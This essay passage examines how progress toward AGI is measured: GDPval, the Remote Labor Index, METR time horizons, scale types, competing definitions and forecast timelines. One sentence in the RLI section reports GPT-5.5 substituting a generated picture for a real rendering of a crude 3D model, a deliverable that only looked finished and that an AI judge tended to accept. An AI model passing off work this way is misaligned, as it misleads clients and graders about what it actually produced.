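This is only 11% less than working without AI. With GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60%, and the same times for running the model and checking its work, the total would be about 275 minutes. The calculation underrates the models in one way, since it discards ties and work that an expert could have repaired. But it also leaves out the harm from serious errors. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, with errors such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

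GDPval is also tidier than a real job. The model gets the full context in one message and never has to ask questions. No task depends on proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication between people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects for a client

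The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests whether an AI agent can deliver the kind of finished projects that freelance clients pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects, mostly from Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. They took freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

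The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
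| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Welingelichte Kringen |

The middle two figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI. The latest figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article by Welingelichte Kringen that cites the ranking of November 10. In that ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project.

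Some of the rise comes from a better harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's standards or the project used up its budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Better models probably account for most of the rise, though. The designers had already extended the time limit and added software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%.

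The score also depends on careful graders. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture of the room, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the model. Graders have to open the 3D file to catch this. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%.

A score of 100% would mean matching a different specialist on every project, which no single freelancer could do. An animator, for example, would probably fail most of the 240 projects, which also include drawing floor plans and mixing audio. The remaining 59 points therefore measure the gap between Fable 5.2 and a whole labour market of specialists. One person working alone might already score lower than Fable 5.2, but nobody has published such a test.

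Weighting the projects by price also changes the result. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch but earned only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), because it succeeded on the cheaper ones. If AGI is defined by economic value, 1.2% is the relevant figure.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability as a length of time. It starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that the model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

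p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the length of the task for a person, and the model itself may take far less time.

A hypothetical model with a 50% time horizon of four hours and b equal to 1 would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. An employer who needs reliable work could therefore describe this model very differently from a researcher who quotes the 50% figure.

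In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave 50% horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

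The problem is a form of saturation. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly everything, including most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and a few results or a different choice of curve can change the estimate a lot. Two models listed at "at least 16 hours" could therefore differ widely in the length of task they complete half the time.

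Even a reliable horizon would not give the distance to AGI. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and people have no score of their own for AI to match, so somebody would have to decide whether AGI requires a horizon of a week, a year or a career.

### One model, three answers

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which is close to the median length of an RLI project. If that horizon applied to freelance work in general, the model should have completed roughly half of the projects, but it completed 4.2%. Brand and Burnham thought it might beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, since it had done very well on an independent version of the test.

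One reason is that the benchmarks test different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software and GDPval's are mostly research and writing, both of which suit language models. RLI leans towards pictures, sound and 3D models, and leaves out back-end programming, because evaluators have to be able to judge the output in a web browser.

The size of each task also affects how well AI scores. A GDPval task typically produces a document or a spreadsheet. An RLI project may need a floor plan, furniture layouts and several renderings that all show the same room, and one inconsistent file can make the whole project fail. If every project had ten parts and an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each part right, it would get all ten right in only about 35% of projects.

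The time a task takes people does not reliably predict how difficult it is for AI. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer, as METR's method assumes. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with project length, and concluded that time horizons do not fit this kind of work. Models may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks should therefore be labeled as a software time horizon.

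### Capability and adoption

All three measures test what AI can do when given a task, not whether anyone uses it for that work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Aguilera Briones holds that a claim to have reached AGI in the economic sense remains undecided until there is evidence that AI is replacing labour, whereas Morris and colleagues would accept a demonstration that AI could replace labour.

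A demonstration that AI can do the work is a better standard than adoption for judging how far AI research has to go. Adoption also depends on law, prices and habit, so a change in licensing rules could move the date of AGI without any change in the technology. Adoption data is still a useful check on tests that are tidier than real work.

So far that data is mixed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post, summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. At the end of that period the best RLI score was still around 4%. The two percentages measure different things. A client who can write the text herself with a chatbot's help can stop hiring long before an agent can complete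 whole projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, so AI also creates some freelance work.

High scores on GDPval and RLI would not mean that whole jobs had disappeared. Brand and Burnham expect a system that saturated both tests to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. The tests leave out most of those activities.

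### Would doing every job be enough?

The case for defining AGI by work is that most people, including governments, employers and workers, want to know whether machines can do people's jobs. They can find out without settling what intelligence is or whether a machine understands anything. A client, for example, can judge a floor plan without a theory of mind. The labour market provides the human baseline, because it already puts a price and a duration on most tasks.

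The main objection is that a system could meet OpenAI's definition without being able to learn. Suppose a developer lists every job that exists today, collects millions of examples of each and trains a model until it does them all better than people. The model would meet the definition. If a new kind of job appeared the next year, a school leaver could learn it in a month, but the model couldn't do it until its developer had collected another million examples. This objection applies Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill without intelligence to the whole economy.

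The best reply comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who think that an AI able to do all current remote work would differ from electronic calculators. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could retrain for jobs that calculators could not do. The AI would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have, and could use them to take over new jobs as they arose.

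They add the condition that the AI does this "without overfitting", meaning without being tuned so closely to the test that its skill doesn't carry over to anything else. The objection is that the AI might be tuned that closely. Chess computers succeeded by such a shortcut, and MIRI gives self-driving cars as another example. Google got its cars to drive themselves partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand.

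However, the variety of work makes this kind of preparation much harder than it was for chess. Freelance projects differ in their files, clients and requirements, so a model that handles thousands of them must generalise to some extent. We can't tell how far from the current scores. 230 of RLI's 240 projects are private, but a developer can still train on similar projects, as with ARC's private puzzles. Fable 5.2's 23-point lead over Fable 5.1 could reflect a broad improvement, practice at this kind of work, or both.

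Morris and colleagues address the objection by including the ability to learn new skills in their definition. Their levels therefore depend on learning as well as finished work, and a tester has to measure both. One way to measure learning would be for the developer to agree not to train the model on entire occupations, such as bookbinding or insurance adjusting. Testers would then give the model the same manuals, practice and feedback that a human trainee gets, and compare the two after a month on the job.

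## Is the distance to AGI a well-defined quantity?

By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Neither score shows what fraction of the way to AGI the model had come, and neither does their average. Whether such a fraction exists depends on the kind of scale underlying the scores.

### What "halfway" requires

The finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who was faster but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal units. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10° to 15° is as large as the step from 15° to 20°. But its zero is a convention, so 20° is not twice as hot as 10° (in Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 68° and 50°). A ratio scale, such as length, has equal units and a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in any unit.

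"Halfway" makes sense on an interval scale if both ends are fixed. The midpoint between 10°C and 20°C is 15°C, and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same midpoint. But a runner who finishes third of five didn't necessarily finish midway between the first and the last. Brockman's claim that OpenAI is "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI therefore requires a starting point, equal units and a fixed end point.

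Test designers can easily produce unequal units by accident. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), relay an example from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. When a test of five-digit arithmetic counts only fully correct answers, models seem to acquire the skill suddenly as they get larger. If the test includes easier problems and gives credit for each correct digit, the improvement is gradual.

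Suppose every answer has five digits and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. A model that gets 50% of the digits right gets only 3% of the answers right. To get half of the answers right, it would need to get 87% of the digits right. The first model is therefore halfway to a perfect score if we count correct digits, but only 3% of the way if we count correct answers, even though both scoring rules rank any two such models in the same order.

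### Five measures of distance

| Measure | Are the units equal? | Is the end point fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Only in terms of reward on one reference machine | No, because nobody has measured the human score |
| ARC percentage | Each puzzle counts equally, however hard it is | Only within one version |
| AGI Score | Only because the researchers chose equal weights | Yes, at 100% |
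| Human percentile | No | Yes, once someone chooses a sample and a percentile |
| Time horizon | Yes in hours, but perhaps not in ability | No |

Changing the reference machine can reverse the order in which universal intelligence ranks two agents. Across machines, then, the measure isn't even ordinal, although it looks like a ratio scale because an agent can earn zero reward.

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, but it would get 50% if ARC Prize didn't square the ratio. Either rule is reasonable, and the games don't determine which one measures distance. Scores from different versions also aren't directly comparable, as Aguilera Briones points out.

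The AGI Score has the clearest end point of the five, but a score of zero does not necessarily mean no ability. On the item about invented facts, a model that gets half the questions wrong scores zero, the same as one that gets them all wrong.

Percentiles are ordinal because they only rank people. If men's heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the 60th percentile is less than 2 cm above the 50th, but the 99th is almost 8 cm above the 89th.

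A time horizon is measured in hours, which are equal units, but the distance still depends on whether one counts hours or doublings. Suppose progress is measured from a horizon of one minute to a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The halfway point is 1,000 hours if one counts hours, but just under six hours if one counts doublings. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in METR's January table, had therefore covered 0.3% of the distance by the first count and nearly half of it by the second. Choosing between these figures requires knowing whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance in ability as going from 500 hours to 1,000.

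None of the five measures supports a statement like "70% of the way to AGI". A gap on a single test can still be well defined. In the word-list example, the system recalled six fewer words than the median adult. Whole systems can sometimes be ranked too. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains of the AGI Score, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead.

### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

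Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that when a person passes a well-constructed medical exam, we assume she can also handle related questions that were not on it. Abilities correlate in people, so an exam can serve as a small sample of a much wider ability. But developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on an exam, so passing is weaker evidence of what else the model can do. For example, GPT-5's full marks for mathematics would have been a poor predictor of its memory.

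Aguilera Briones makes the same point about tests borrowed from psychology. A century of use has shown that examiners can give these tests consistently, but not that the items measure the same property in a machine as in a person (measurement invariance).

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) describes a 2025 study, co-written by Walter Quattrociocchi, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, but the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material explicitly flagged the uncertainty.

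Someone who checked only how often the ratings agreed would have concluded that the models weighed evidence as people do. The study shows how a test can miss a difference that would matter to anyone relying on the ratings, though it does not show that newer models behave the same way.

A correlation between machines' abilities would not be enough to make human tests valid for them. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs for many tasks. More hardware would improve its performance on many of the tasks at once, so its scores would probably correlate. But it still might not be able to transfer what it learned in one area to another.

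### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, its former director of research, compare the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many kinds of calculation. Older AI systems did only the tasks that engineers had planned for, while a language model can attempt a task its designers never thought of after a user describes it or gives a few examples. They consider this ability the decisive step, and they think a system with none of the remaining flaws, including those that people share, would be a superintelligence.

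In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. Erika Johnson of the same university summarises their argument. They want to judge machines by the standard we apply to individual people, none of whom knows everything or can do every task. They look for evidence at three levels:

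- adequate conversation, of the kind a Turing test requires
- expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels. They argue that inventing facts does not disqualify a machine, because people have false memories. They also think a body is unnecessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

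Comparing models with individual people is a fair correction to tests such as the Remote Labor Index, on which no single person could get a perfect score. But it raises the validity problem. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a teenager's general ability because we know what else such teenagers can usually do. For a model, testers have to check those other abilities separately.

### The case that it is not near

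The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), where he called predictions of AGI "nothing new" and still untrue. In another post that year, he accused Shane Legg of lowering the bar. Legg had defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and thought it was not far off. Marcus wrote that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, and that an AGI should likewise do what people ask of it or decline.

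The calculator example shows what we expect of a tool, not what general intelligence requires. A person who makes mistakes in long multiplication doesn't lack general intelligence. Marcus's own definition requires only flexibility, resourcefulness and "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", a standard people can meet.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. In 2023 he listed learning the rules of a game from modest instruction as one of the things people could do but language models could not. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 without any instructions.

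Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on broader claims in their 2026 article. They write that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up tasks and correct the results. They also accuse those who announce AGI of redefining it as either success on benchmarks or the ability to do economically useful work.

The history of the term only partly supports that accusation. Goertzel and Pennachin's book stressed learning, but Gubrud's earlier definition tied AGI to useful work.

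The two sides also disagree about whether behavior can show that a system is generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce the same output. Researchers once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it even with new photographs, but this was no sign of abstract reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a good test should be sufficient however the system works inside, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test.

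These positions are closer than they look. The difference between the models and the people who rated news sources showed up in behavior when the researchers looked at confidence as well as the final rating. A hidden difference in process matters for measurement if it changes the system's behavior in some situation, and a wider test can look for such changes.

### The case that the question is badly posed

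Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that there is an end point worth measuring towards. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not doubt that it had worked. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- **Impact on the world.** A definition such as OpenAI's describes the state of the economy as much as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people, however capable it is.
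- **Internal workings.** Researchers can't easily observe whether a system understands or reasons as people do.
- **Behavior in tests.** Developers learn to beat the benchmarks without making systems that are useful elsewhere.

They conclude that people will be able to say whether a system was AGI only after seeing its effects. They also suggest that observers disagree about the same model because each has a different field of work in mind, and the gap between a model's general capabilities and a useful product varies greatly between fields.

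Their argument is stronger against treating AGI as a single moment with immediate consequences than against measuring capability, because a researcher can want to know what a system can do whether or not anyone adopts it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the reference point. They argue that people specialize in what evolution required of them and can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

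They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. In their view, universal intelligence is not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is not consistent, because it calls human abilities general. OpenAI's is not assessable, because testers would have to keep adding tasks forever.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement, which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. Speed has equal units and a true zero, which is an advantage over most of the measures above. But a tester would still have to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what makes a task useful. They also give no score for any current system.

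The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and considers the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless, except for the general factor that psychologists calculate from people's IQ tests. He compares that factor to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

When two sides disagree about the distance to AGI, we can drop the word "AGI" and ask both to predict what a system will do in a particular test. If their predictions match, they disagree only about the word.

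The blog post *AGI is Here* calls recent models "minimum viable AGI". It concedes that they lack much of what people expected AGI to include, such as fully solved continual learning and a robot body. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 could not store new memories, and they did not call it AGI. Both sides would probably agree that a model with no notes won't remember Monday's word list on Tuesday, but they disagree about whether a model with that limitation should be called AGI.

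Goldfeder and colleagues' dispute with Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk is also largely about words. Hassabis and Musk objected that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but reply that even if it is true, people with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be correct, which leaves the question of whether "general" should describe an ideal brain or a real one. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the charge of arguing over semantics by saying that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, since imitating people may be too narrow a goal.

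Other disagreements would remain even if researchers stopped using the word. Marcus and his co-authors expect high test scores to be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already saw competence at novel tasks in the models of 2023. Researchers can test this disagreement by giving models new work. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, which is also a factual claim that better definitions won't settle.

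Even a purely verbal dispute can have consequences. Fletcher and Khan report that independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk claims in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the word applies to a system, even if no one disputes what the system can do.

### Judging a claim by five families

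Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for such cases in June 2026. He sorts definitions into five families, and the procedure is to work out what each family implies about a claim. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | What counts as achievement | Is the claim established? |
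|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Doing chosen tasks better than people | Possibly, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability ontology | A position in a framework such as the levels of AGI | No, the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric parity | Matching the full profile of human abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory |
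| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, the best competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 |

Aguilera Briones argues that the claim sounds convincing because its standard is the well-educated adult from the psychometric family, but it is based on only a selection of tasks. Psychometric parity would require the system to match that adult across the whole profile.

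The procedure also rates the definitions themselves as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people would agree on the outcome of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it specifies if the system must act on its own
- whether it makes the standard of comparison precise
- whether the rules stay stable over time

The psychometric and skill-acquisition families of definitions did best, with three high ratings each. Performance superiority got four low ratings, mainly because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine the ratings into a total, so his procedure gives no distance. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules.

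The verdict in the last row is already out of date because GPT-6 Astra's 95% on ARC-AGI-2 removes the evidence for it, although practice on similar puzzles may explain part of that score. The procedure is also untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, the criteria and the claim and did all the rating himself, and he acknowledges that other people would need to repeat the exercise to validate it. For now, the procedure is mainly useful for making anyone who announces AGI specify the family, the tasks and the comparison group.

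### Working without a definition

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI answered the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. He wrote that people often do useful work on things they can't define precisely, such as "number" and "self-driving car". Merchants did sums for thousands of years before mathematicians agreed on what a number was. Muehlhauser expected to replace his own working definition, Nilsson's employment test, within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

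His reply is a good defence of research on AGI. Engineers can give a model a better memory, and testers can show that it recalls more words than the previous one, without agreeing on whether either model is AGI. But his reply doesn't support claims about what fraction of the distance remains. An engineer in 2005 could build a better self-driving car without defining "self-driving", but to say that the work was 70% complete, she would have needed to specify the roads, the weather and how often a person could take the wheel.

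## Can a distance be turned into a date?

The obvious way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress. On the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (March 2023) got 27% and GPT-5 (August 2025) got 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months, or about one point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take just under 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in January 2029.

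### One point a month

As with the word list, more than one curve fits the two scores. If the AGI Score grows by the same percentage each month, it reaches 100% in June 2027. If instead the gap to 100% keeps shrinking by 41% every 29 months, as it did when it fell from 73 points to 43, the score reaches 90% in spring 2032 and never reaches 100%.

The total also hides where the points came from. The table extends each domain at its own speed.

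| Domain | Points gained, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points still missing | Full marks at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | November 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
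| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |

Ten of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so those gains can't happen again. Three domains that gained nothing account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If every domain kept its own pace, the total would be about 74% in January 2029, then reach 77% in 2032 and rise no further.

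So the same two models give January 2029 or never, depending on whether we extend the total or its parts. "Never" isn't credible either, because GPT-5 gained 17 points in three domains where GPT-4 had none. Memory storage could jump in the same way if a developer releases a model that keeps learning while people use it, but we can't tell from the scores when that will happen. It didn't seem close in the summer of 2026. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to check whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle.

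Hendrycks and colleagues forecast only one year ahead. In October 2025, they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year because problems such as invented facts and continual learning remained unsolved. That year has passed without a newer score to check the forecast against.

### A scale built from many tests

To estimate a speed, we need many models measured on one scale over several years. Single benchmarks saturate too quickly for that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how to avoid this problem by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale.

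The joins work because different benchmarks share some of the same models. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model connects the other two. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

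where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Take an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2. A model at 130 would score 12% on it and a model at 150 would score 88%. Another 20 points of capability would add only 12 percentage points, because the test is nearly used up. The index can keep rising as long as harder tests take over.

Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the best available model's score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 166. At 14 points a year, the width of that interval alone equals more than five months of progress.

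The speed has not been constant. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the new leader, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. A forecaster with only those two figures would have concluded that progress had stopped. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Someone who extended the earlier trend in April 2024 from the leading model's score of 127.6 would have expected the level of Claude Fable 5 in August 2028, more than two years later than it was actually reached.

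A date also requires a threshold for AGI, and the index has none. Epoch calls an ECI value "an abstract number". The current trend would reach a threshold of 175 in spring 2027, 200 in early 2029, and 250 in autumn 2032. All three thresholds are invented, and nobody has published a reason to prefer one of them.

Testing people on the same benchmarks would probably give many human levels, with no obvious way to choose among them. A tester could find where each human score falls on each curve and read off the matching capability. But the curves come from the pattern of strengths found in AI models, and people have a different pattern. The same person would probably come out well below GPT-4 on a test of specialist knowledge and well above it on ARC-AGI-1.

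### Doubling times

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at least has units that are meaningful outside AI. Its growth is also steadier on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, so Epoch AI takes logarithms before testing for acceleration.

However, published doubling times differ. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. Epoch AI found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, so the estimates differ partly because some include older models than others.

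The choice of end point matters about as much as the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The table starts there and shows when the trend would reach three possible end points, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required for AGI | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
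| A working year | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| A 40-year career | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 |

The table spans only about six years, but its dates depend on two assumptions. The first is that the doublings continue four to thirteen more times, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The second is that other kinds of work follow the same trend as software.

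### Will the speed hold?

A trend is more trustworthy if we know what drives it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives about 11-fold growth in "effective compute" a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

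Tenfold annual growth in effective compute does not determine how fast abilities will grow. If each new step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, this growth allows one step a year and progress is linear. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome is possible, or anything in between.

They also consider a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Growth could then be faster than exponential for a while, until some kind of shortage slows it and the curve becomes S-shaped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, cites preliminary evidence that such a loop could compress years of advances into months or less. AI systems already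 write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the paper predicts that they will automate most AI research and development within a few years. Some forecasters think the loop is close. The AI Futures Project put "the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

Anyone who extends a trend line to 2029 is therefore assuming that the feedback will be weak or that new obstacles will cancel it. The past data can't confirm that assumption, because research was much less automated when the models in that data were built.

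### How far the definition moves the date

Forecasters can avoid curves altogether and simply state when they expect AGI. They still have to be told what it is. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs two questions that differ mainly in how much they demand:

- **"Weakly general" AI.** One system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language-comprehension test and on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.
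- **The "first general" AI system.** One system must pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who try to expose it, answer questions across many subjects, write working programs and assemble a model car from instructions.

In late July 2026, the median dates were August 2028 and October 2032.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and asks them about two end points. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines the first, "high-level machine intelligence", as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second end point, full automation of labour, concerns occupations instead of tasks. As VentureBeat quotes the survey, an occupation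 is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents forecast the year when this will be true of all occupations.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that researchers in the latest round put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and on full automation by 2098.

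The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a demanding version of AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so the date by which she considered AGI 50% likely would be later.

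A looser definition gives a much earlier date. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% said such a system already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

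| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Wide range of intellectual tasks, level of a well-trained person | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| "First general" AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
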